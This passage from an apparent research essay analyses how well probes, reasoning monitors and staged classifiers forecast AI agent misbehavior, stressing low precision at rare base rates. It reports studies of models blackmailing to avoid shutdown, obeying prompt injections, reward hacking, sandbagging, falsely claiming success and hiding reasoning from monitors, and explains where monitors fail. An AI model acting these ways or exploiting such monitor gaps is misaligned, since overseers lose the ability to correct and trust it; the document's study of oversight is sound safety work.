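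The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also used supplied openings. Fomin and colleagues took 500 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions, gave the model between 15% and 55% of each, and recorded whether it continued the bad advice or corrected itself. They used a probe on the last supplied token to predict the outcome. Its best AUROC was 0.801, and its accuracy was about 5 percentage points above the 76% achieved by always predicting a correction. The same activations predicted the question's subject almost perfectly (0.999). When the researchers trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, the gain over always predicting a correction disappeared in five of the six pairings.

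Gemma-3-27B-IT played an office assistant that learns from a company inbox that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers derived directions for emotions from short stories and tracked them in the model's activations as the scenario moved toward blackmail. The scores for desperation and anger rose at the turn that triggered the blackmail, but only in response to what the transcript contained by then. Two transcripts that were identical up to token 12,704 also had identical activations up to that point, so the scores gave no early warning of how the transcripts would diverge.

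The researchers also added the desperation direction to Gemma's activations as it wrote, which raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to about 20%. A random direction of the same size raised it to about 17%, and directions for cats, weather, sports and geography raised it too. Most of the increase therefore came from disturbing the activations, not from desperation in particular.

These results count against forecasting to different degrees. The Qwen direction was built without any examples of misbehavior, so its failure is evidence against that shortcut but only weak evidence about probes trained on actions. The Gemma transcripts differed only in a message that had not yet arrived, so no monitor could have told them apart before it did, though one could still have estimated the chance of blackmail from the shared part. The Llama result is the most informative because that probe was trained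 on what the model went on to do. It found a real but small signal, mostly confined to a single subject.

In the paper's terms, a probe reads the situation if its score depends on facts that would be the same whichever action followed. To read the coming action, it has to give different scores to runs that look alike but end differently. Fomin and colleagues propose two controls. A probe should still work on scenarios and actions that were not in its training data. If researchers claim that a direction drives the misbehavior, adding that direction should change behavior more than adding directions for unrelated concepts does. An operator who only needs an alarm can skip the second control, since a signal that accompanies misbehavior without causing it is still useful if it works in new settings.

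Many probes may fail the first control because they rely on particular words in the prompt. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent by removing the most predictive words from the prompts. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, so these probes had depended heavily on vocabulary.

### Comparing agents that faced the same attack

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, recovered some of the missing signal. The study used AgentDojo's hidden hostile instructions and an agent built on a small Qwen model. Sinha calls the presence of these instructions *exposure* and the model's later unsafe tool call *commitment*. Sinha trained the first probe in the usual way, to distinguish unsafe runs from all other runs.

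| What happened in the run | Runs | Flagged before the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text, unsafe call | 141 | 141 |
| Hostile text, no unsafe call | 99 | 99 |
| No hostile text | 40 | 18 |

The probe's 100% recall is misleading on its own, because the probe also flagged all 99 agents that encountered an attack but did not make the unsafe call. Its false positive rate was 84% and its precision was 55%, in a test set where half the runs were unsafe.

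Sinha then trained new probes on only the 240 runs with hostile text, so that detecting the attack no longer helped. The AUROC on those runs rose from 0.672 to 0.853. Part of the gain came from a better type of probe, since the original type improved only to 0.763. The result held for two other model families, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.912. So activations can carry information about what the agent is about to do, but probes trained on the usual examples can miss it.

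The probe's score does not justify collecting activations, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text also scored 0.855. When Sinha kept each user task entirely in either the training or the test data, the two scores fell to 0.780 and 0.795. Activations had a clearer advantage in detecting exposure, and they remain useful where the text is hidden or has been cleaned up. When asked how likely it was to comply with the hostile text, the Qwen model scored only 0.615, although it recognized the presence of an attack almost perfectly.

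An AUROC of 0.853 still means that an agent that stayed safe gets a higher score than one that did not in about 15% of comparisons. The runs were only three steps long, which limited the lead time to two steps. With other wordings of the attack, the best probe dropped to 0.572, while the simpler type held at 0.756. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained probes would flag runs with no attack, which would be nearly all runs for most operators.

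### Circumstances and conduct in crime forecasting

Sinha's first probe had the same kind of flaw as crime forecasts based on a person's circumstances. Operation LASER raised the scores of people on parole or probation. That status may be more common among people who go on to offend, but many others share it, and it describes nothing they are currently doing. Chicago's list did not separate likely offenders from likely victims. Similarly, an agent that has read hostile text is the target of someone else's attack, whether or not it later does harm.

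A forecast based on circumstances can still justify some response, such as the visible patrols sent to PredPol's boxes. An operator who learns that hostile text has reached an agent can remove the text or restrict the agent's tools. To justify stopping the agent because it will obey the text, the operator needs evidence that distinguishes it from the 99 agents that did not. Researchers can collect such evidence by rerunning a model many times from the same point and counting the outcomes.

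### Predicting the answer from partial reasoning

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, forecast the behavior of four open models that write out their reasoning. They used six sets of prompts, on topics such as refusing harmful requests, obeying injected instructions and flattering the user. After each sentence of a response, they had the model write the rest ten times. If seven of the ten continuations showed the behavior, the label for that point was 70%. They then trained a linear probe to predict this percentage from the model's activations at the end of the sentence.

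The probe picked the likelier outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. Its percentages were typically off by 10 to 20 points on free-form answers and by 20 to 30 points on multiple-choice questions. An operator who wanted to halt runs at a 50% risk could not rely on such a probe to tell a 40% risk from a 60% risk.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the model, not the probe. Depending on the model and the behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts led to different outcomes on different tries. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a harmful request if its response began with "Okay" and a 40% chance if it began with "Alright". Neither outcome could have been predicted with confidence before that first word.

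Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on final answers, where the behavior was already present. These probes were much worse at predicting behavior from earlier sentences, although the difference shrank toward the end of the reasoning. A probe that detects misbehavior well may therefore not forecast it well.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave models only harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, so the probe could not predict refusals just by detecting that a request was harmful. With the full reasoning, the probe's F1 score for refusals (which combines precision and recall) was 69 to 74 on three benchmarks for the main model, compared with 52 to 65 for the best monitor that read the reasoning as text. The probe also beat seven graduate students who read the reasoning, though on only 60 examples. Its lead was less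 clear on two other models, where it had the higher F1 but a text classifier did as well or better on a measure that covers all thresholds.

The probe's F1 was about 50 before the model began reasoning, compared with about 27 for random guessing, so much of what the probe could predict was available from the request alone. Its F1 rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end of the reasoning, and Chan and colleagues judged that the probe needed about half the reasoning to be reliable.

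A monitor's accuracy also depends on how it combines readings over time. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran probes at every token in seven reasoning models. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so halting on any one reading would be close to arbitrary. Keeping the strongest activations seen so far predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone.

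However, their probes did almost as well when the training labels recorded only whether a text was harmful, not what the model did with it. For one Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.959 with those labels and about 0.97 with labels based on the model's own answers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues present this as an advantage, because nobody has to generate and label thousands of answers. It also suggests that the probes mainly detected harmful content in the text rather than signs of what the model would do. When the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, the probes caught only about 40% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%.

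All three studies tested predictions of a single answer to a single prompt, in open models with at most 32 billion parameters. An agent keeps receiving new information as it makes tool calls, and none of the studies measured how well a probe would predict its behavior across several calls.

### Hazards, options and plans in written reasoning

An agent can state what it intends to do in its written reasoning, which a monitor can't learn from a risky situation alone. In the customer-feedback run, the agent might write that the records contain phone numbers, that it could attach the working file, or that it will now email the file through the outside service. The first statement identifies a hazard, which a careful agent would also do. The second describes an option the agent may reject. Only the third states a plan, so it is much better grounds for a halt than the other two.

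A monitor that looks for harmful content in the reasoning will confuse the three. Chan and colleagues tested this by running harmfulness classifiers on the reasoning and predicting a harmful answer whenever a classifier flagged it. On two of the three benchmarks, the F1 score was only about 52. Some reasoning discussed the harmful request in detail and ended in a refusal. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

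Agents that act through tools show the same gap. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on tasks with a hidden conflict, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, depending on the model. When asked directly, the same agents had classified 81% to 89% of the harmful actions they carried out as ones that should be stopped. The conflict also appeared in the agents' written reasoning in at least 76% of harmful runs by DeepSeek-1017, in 62% by Qwen3.8-Max and in 50% by GLM-5.3-Flash.

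A monitor that caught every such note could therefore have flagged at least half of these harmful runs before the damage, without a forecast from activations. Its precision would depend on how often agents write similar notes in harmless runs. There is reason to expect false alarms, since when models judged the tasks without reasoning first, their answer was to stop in 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and in 38% to 44% of the harmless counterparts.

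*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found a matching pattern in activations. Probes trained while a model was judging whether an action was safe still worked when the model was choosing an action, with AUROCs of up to 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756 for three models. The activations still carried information about the danger, even though the models' actions often did not follow their judgments. A strong danger signal therefore shows that the model represents the risk, but the model may still either take the action or refrain.

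### How much the reasoning leaves out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is a valuable extra layer of safety but an incomplete record of how a model reaches its output. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the reasoning appeared safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of their samples, depending on the model and the data. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had no warning in those cases.

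A model's written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing the steps down. Fewer tasks meet that condition as models get better at working without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute measures how difficult a math problem a model can solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it had managed problems of about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

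OpenAI's view has also become less optimistic. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little ability to control what appears in their reasoning, and called this reassuring. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase that control, and that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Penalizing a model during training for what it writes can make this monitoring even harder, as the section on feedback loops explains.

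The absence of a harmful plan in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago. An explicit plan to email customer data is still good evidence of misbehavior in a newer model, provided the monitor can distinguish a plan from an option the model is only considering. An operator who lowers an agent's risk score because its reasoning looks harmless would have to measure again, for each new model, how often harmful runs begin with such reasoning.

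## Precision when misbehavior is rare

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on collections where harmful runs were common. Real agents probably misbehave much less often, which would lower a monitor's precision. An operator who knows the monitor's recall and false positive rate can calculate how far its precision would fall.

### Calculating precision

SafetyDrift, which scores a run from its task category and the data and tools the agent has used so far, flagged 94.7% of harmful test runs and 11.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs were harmful, it would flag about 95 of them along with about 1,168 of the 9,900 harmless runs. So 95 of the 1,263 flagged runs would be harmful, a precision of 7.5%, compared with 90% on the test set.

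Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision at any prevalence. With *π* for prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all runs that are harmless but flagged.

A better monitor also has low precision, but only when misbehavior is even rarer. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that go rogue partway through a task, for example by hiding passwords in a code commit. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones.

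| Share of runs that are harmful | SafetyDrift's precision | StepShield judge's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (SafetyDrift's test set) | 90% | 95% |
| 8.1% (StepShield's largest test set) | 41% | 60% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Dhodapkar and Pishori give 95% confidence intervals of 83% to 99% for SafetyDrift's recall and 5% to 27% for its false positive rate. At a prevalence of 1%, precision is 17% at the favorable ends of both intervals and 3% at the unfavorable ends. The StepShield judge's false positive rate of 5.6% is based on only 6 flagged runs out of 108 clean runs in a held-out set.

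A flag multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by *R*/*F*, which is about 8 for SafetyDrift and 17 for the StepShield judge. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a SafetyDrift flag raises them to about 8 to 999. For most flags to be right, *R*/*F* has to exceed the odds against harm, which requires a false positive rate below the prevalence. Improving recall helps much less than lowering the false positive rate. If SafetyDrift caught every harmful run, its precision at 1% prevalence would rise only from 7.5% to 7.9%, whereas halving its false positive rate would raise it to 14%.

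In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) described this problem in computer security. His example was a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that caught all of these records could flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize attacks.

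### Which harmless runs the monitor sees

The formula is accurate only if the false positive rate stays the same outside the test, which it may not. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in a tool's output. They first reviewed eleven published evaluations. In test sets that mixed attacks or other anomalies with normal samples, 16% to 86% of samples were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share.

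One of several detectors they then built themselves, a simple classifier based on the agent's tools and general behavior, had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked. For every 1,000 sessions, an analyst would get about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be real attacks.

The classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when the harmless group contained only ordinary runs and 3.9% when it contained only hard negatives. An operator whose agents do security testing or move customer data between systems would probably have more hard negatives, so its false positive rate may be three times the published one.

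Those detectors scored finished sessions, whereas *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can forecast misbehavior. It contains 1,000 written action sequences, half ethical and half unethical, in which the early steps of both kinds look acceptable. In one unethical sequence, an agent helping with university admissions publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants would suit which faculty, all to prepare for favoring chosen candidates. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

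The benchmark reports precision when 8% of sequences are unethical. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical sequences, but its precision was 35%. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers without reasoning first had 89% precision and missed 27%. GPT-5.4 had no false positives and missed 31%. None of the seven models listed met both of the benchmark's fairly lenient standards, which were to miss at most 25% of unethical sequences and have at least 70% precision.

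The same error rates give lower precision when harmful runs are rarer. If 1% of runs were harmful, Gemma's precision would be about 6% and Qwen's about 49%. GPT-5.4's perfect score is harder to project because its reliability depends on how many harmless runs the test included. With no false flags in 500 harmless runs, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, nine in ten flags would then be false. A monitor that makes no errors in a test of this size may therefore still be too imprecise to use when misbehavior is rare.

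### How false flags add up over a run

Some error rates are measured per run and others per action, and a per-action rate understates how often a run will be falsely flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. If each check has a 0.4% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a harmless run's chance of passing *n* checks without a false flag is 0.996 to the power *n*.

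| Checked actions in a harmless run | Chance of at least one false flag at 0.4% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 98% | almost 100% |

The 8.5% column uses the false-positive rate of auto mode's first, faster filter alone. Auto mode does not check file reads or edits inside the project folder, so a session with 200 checked actions would be long. But agents now work for hours, and an operator who halted at every flag would needlessly stop more than half of such sessions. To keep false halts to 1% of 200-check runs, the false-positive rate per check must be about one in 20,000.

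Errors are unlikely to be independent. If an unusual but legitimate command triggers the monitor once, it will probably trigger it again when the agent repeats it. The average number of false flags in 200 checks stays at 0.8, but the flags are concentrated in fewer runs. If they came in bursts of four, about 18% of harmless runs would contain at least one. SafetyDrift is close to the extreme case of this clustering, since the task category seems to determine its flags. A harmless debugging run would probably never get one, however long it lasted, while a harmless data-handling run would get one almost immediately.

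An operator can measure errors per run from the start instead of guessing how they accumulate over repeated checks. PrefixGuard's 10% limit on false alarms applies to whole runs, so it already accounts for repeated checks, but only in runs about as long as those used for calibration.

### How often agents misbehave

All these calculations depend on the prevalence of misbehavior, for which there is little public evidence. The two benchmarks use figures near 8%, but neither figure was measured on agents. *PreAct-Bench* took its figure from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, which it calls a stand-in for how often models misbehave. Felicia and colleagues chose 8.1% for their largest test set and describe it as conservative compared with the failure rates in other benchmarks. They also say they could not build the benchmark from real logs partly because genuine rogue events are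 "too rare for statistical evaluation", which suggests that the true rate is far below 8%.

Tests that tempt agents to misbehave produce higher rates, which vary widely. The safety company Gray Swan measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent fools the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of test scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that had failed a task claimed to have completed it in 3% of failures in simulated telecom support and 45% to 48% in two other customer-service settings from the same benchmark. No single rate of misbehavior applies to all agents, and the rate may change by a factor of ten or more when an operator switches models or gives an agent a new kind of work.

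The largest count from real use comes from OpenAI. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company's monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million runs, the monitor raised about one moderate-severity alert for every 20,000 runs.

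The prevalence of misbehavior could be higher or lower than this alert rate. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehavior, so the number of spontaneous cases was smaller. But the count also leaves out misbehavior below the moderate level and any cases the monitor missed. The monitor had caught every case that employees reported on their own, but employees would tend to notice the obvious ones.

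A monitor also cannot count misbehavior in activity it doesn't read. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the system from inside the company, partly to estimate how much agent activity it covered. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic as of July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding the system.

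If the error rates are known, an operator can correct an alert count. With *A* for the share of runs flagged:

*π* = (*A* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

If a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 8% of runs, the implied prevalence of misbehavior is 3.2%. This kind of estimate is unreliable when misbehavior is rare, because a small error in the false positive rate can change it several-fold. If the same monitor flags 5.1% of runs, the implied prevalence is 0.1%, but if its false positive rate is really 4.5%, the implied prevalence is 0.6%. Reading a random sample of runs avoids this problem, but reviewers would have to read about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding even one example of something that happens once in 10,000.

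This explains how AI auditors could catch about 98% of reward hacking yet raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, as OpenTools reported in November 2026 in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. In the underlying study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave language models METR's collection of agent logs, in which human reviewers had labeled misbehavior, and asked the models to find the same cases. At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

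The 98% recall is consistent with three false alarms for every two catches if the false positive rate is 5% and about 3.3% of runs are reward hacking. If only 1% of runs were, the monitor would raise five false alarms for each catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors do not seem feasible where an operator has to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average. Those estimates depend on the correction above, so they should work better for common misbehavior than for rare misbehavior.

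### Police forecasts that rarely came true

Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence had the same problem. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list's first year, when it held 426 names. Only three of those people were among the 405 homicide victims of the following year, so precision and recall were both about 0.7%.

People on the list were still killed at nearly 50 times the average rate, which was 0.015% per person (405 homicides in a city of about 2.7 million). A forecast can identify people at 50 times the average risk and still be wrong more than 99% of the time if the event is rare enough. Saunders and colleagues also compared the people listed with similar people who were not, and found no difference in how often they became victims of a shooting or homicide. Much of the 50-fold difference therefore probably came from characteristics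 shared by many people left off the list.

Chicago later scored almost 400,000 people, according to the city's inspector general. Even if 4,000 of them had been shot within a year, that would have been 1%. When everyone has a score, whoever picks the threshold decides which scores lead to action.

Forecasts about places did no better by this measure. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, examined 23,631 forecasts that the maker of PredPol produced for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), it found that fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The analysis used forecasts for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols had not prevented the predicted crimes.

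PredPol's developers defended their method by comparing its forecasts with those of police crime analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler and colleagues (2015), two of whom founded the company, reported that the software's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' did. This defense has some merit, because each box covers a small area for a few hours, so even an excellent forecaster would usually name a box where nothing happens, and some crimes go unreported. Officers also have to patrol somewhere, so it is useful to identify a better-than-average place. But the defense works only for a response that would be reasonable at a precision of 0.5%, as driving a patrol car past may be. Stopping an agent in the middle of its work is harder to justify this way, because the operator doesn't have to stop any agent.

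### Checking in stages

The usual remedy is to run a low-compute monitor that deliberately flags too much, then recheck only the flagged cases with a more thorough one. In auto mode, the first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to lean toward blocking. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full pipeline missed 17%. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

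Anthropic does not say how common such actions are. If the figure were one in 1,000, then 100,000 checked actions would give these results:

| | Harmful actions flagged (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged (of 99,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage discards 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the real catches. This improves precision considerably, but four out of five remaining flags are still false. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the two stages together would have a precision of only 2%. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

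OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This design improves precision because each layer again multiplies the odds that a flagged run is harmful. The next table uses invented rates to show how three layers could handle 10 million runs, of which 1,000 are harmful.

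| Layer | Recall / false positive rate | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95% / 5% | 950 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Reviewing model | 90% / 2% | 855 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Investigative agent | 90% / 5% | 770 | 500 | 61% |

None of the three layers is remarkable, and at a prevalence of one in 10,000, most flags from any one of them alone would be wrong. Together they produce flags that are more often right than wrong, though they miss 230 misbehaving runs. The layers that use the most compute also have far fewer runs to read. The agent at the end examines about 11,000 runs instead of 10 million.

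But the table multiplies the rates as if each layer's errors were independent. Suppose that 1% of the harmless runs the probe wrongly flags, or 5,000 runs, look so much like misbehavior that every later layer flags them too. The final number of harmless runs flagged is then about 5,500 instead of 500, and the precision drops from 61% to 12%. A fourth layer that reads the same material would not filter out those 5,000 runs. OpenAI's red-team exercises are a real example, since a staged attack should look like an attack to any monitor that reads the transcript. A fact from outside the transcript, such as a record of who had scheduled the test, would show that the attack was staged.

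Auto mode's two stages have little of this independence. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools returned, and only the final instruction differs. If an agent attached an existing file to an email by name, neither stage could check what was in it. Anthropic withholds the missing text mainly because an agent or an attacker could use it to manipulate the classifier into a wrong decision. Anthropic measured the two stages together, so its published rates already include the overlap. Multiplying two error rates from separate studies would be a mistake because it would ignore any such overlap.

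Correlation between stages reduces misses when every stage must flag a run, because more of the stages' misses then fall on the same runs. Shared blind spots matter more when an operator runs several monitors side by side and acts on a flag from any of them, because the second monitor is there to catch what the first missed. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwriting its history. A second monitor that interpreted consent equally loosely would miss the same cases.

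Forecasts gain less from a second stage of review than checks on a proposed action do. Auto mode's second stage has the whole command to review, but a second monitor that rereads the first half of a run still lacks the second half, and may be wrong for the same reason as the first monitor. In Sinha's experiment, the first probe flagged agents that had read hostile text but would not obey it, and a second model that noticed the text would probably flag them too. New evidence about the future mostly comes from waiting another step or two, which uses up lead time. Slow layers of review use it up too. SecurityBrief New Zealand described OpenAI's monitor as checking actions after the fact, and said that faster processing might eventually allow checks beforehand.

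Most of these designs end with human review, which is not always reliable. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave auditors up to 90 minutes with records of AI research projects, some of them sabotaged. Their final AUROC was 0.59, barely better than guessing. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly suspected 31% of the honest work. At 1% prevalence, only about 1.6% of their flags would be real, compared with 1% if they picked projects at random. Subtle sabotage in a long research project is unusually hard to detect, and a reviewer can judge a leaked customer file much more easily. Still, an operator should also measure the reviewers' error rates before relying on them to correct a weak forecast.

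### Narrower targets and better evidence

A monitor can also target a narrower kind of misbehavior. *hacktrace* (2026) describes detectors for shortcuts that a model takes while writing code, such as hard-coding an expected answer or tampering with the tests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best version caught 98% of these shortcuts. Its precision would be 50% at 1% prevalence, compared with SafetyDrift's 7.5%, but only 9% if one run in 1,000 contained a shortcut. Detection also depended on the type of shortcut. One probe-based version caught 92% overall but 71% where the model could edit the tests.

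An operator can also narrow the target by monitoring only the kinds of work in which misbehavior is common. If 10% of an operator's email runs leak data and almost none of its debugging runs do, the same monitor will be far more precise on the email runs. However, in Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication tasks, every run ended in a labeled violation, so a flag was bound to be correct but gave the operator no new information about whether a violation would come. When violations are that common, it makes more sense to change the task or the agent's permissions than to forecast each run.

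Detectors that need little compute can help even when their flags are too unreliable to act on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used simple word-frequency classifiers to rank runs in which an agent might have falsely claimed success. For the same number of human reviews, the classifiers caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model judge. Reviewers can use such scores to decide which runs to check first, which requires only that the scores rank runs well.

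More capable monitors can lower the false positive rate directly. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, the drop in false positives raises precision from 9.6% to 32%, and the small loss in recall has little effect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) likewise found that a more capable monitor was better at telling attempts to cheat from honest failures, which are among the harmless runs most likely to be flagged.

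The gain did not carry over to the other benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used. On that benchmark, AlignmentCheck flagged 31.3% of harmless runs with Claude and 22.1% with Llama. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 5.4% with Claude and 7.3% with Llama. Claude, the better model, did worse on both measures. Detectors that the researchers had trained on this second benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo. One of them had been almost perfect on its own data, but it had apparently learned the wording of the templates used to generate the training runs.

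An operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own agents. Almost all ordinary runs are harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is close to its false positive rate, and 3,000 typical runs without a single flag would be good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Recall is much harder to establish because it requires examples of real misbehavior, and Anthropic had collected only 52, even with its own employees' sessions to draw on.

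## How likely harm must be before a halt is worth its cost

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, only about 0.8% of SafetyDrift's flags are correct, as calculated in the previous section. An operator could still benefit from acting on those flags, depending on how much harm a correct halt prevents and how much damage a wrong one does.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a run causes harm if it continues, and *L* the loss from that harm. Let *r* be the share of that loss that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run.

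| | Run would cause harm (chance *p*) | Run is harmless (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | *L* | 0 |
| Stop | (1 − *r*)*L* | *C* |

Continuing costs *pL* on average, and stopping costs *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is cheaper when *prL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rL*)

The table is a simple case of a cost model in *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018), which studied alarms for office procedures such as loan applications and unemployment benefits. The model also includes a cost for every intervention, whether or not it was needed. If all of *C* is a cost of that kind, such as a reviewer's time, the threshold becomes *C*/*rL*, which is almost the same when *C* is small.

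Suppose a leak would cost $100,000 and a stop now would prevent 80% of that, so *rL* is $80,000. A pause that costs $20 is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.025%, and discarding a run worth $2,000 is worthwhile if the chance is above about 2.4%. If a monitor's flags have 0.8% precision, they justify pausing a run but not discarding it. Of 1,000 flags, 8 are correct, and acting on those saves $640,000. Pausing the other 992 runs costs $19,840, while discarding them costs $1,984,000. At this precision, stopping is worthwhile if a wrong stop costs less than about $645.

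The example uses the same *r* for both responses, but a pause prevents harm only if the reviewer then recognizes the danger. If reviewers missed half of the harmful runs, *r* would be 0.4 and the threshold for a pause would double to 0.05%, still far below 0.8%.

An operator has to measure *r* and *C*, because even an accurate monitor can trigger a response that does more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that predicted when agents would fail a task with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% under the least damaging version of this response.

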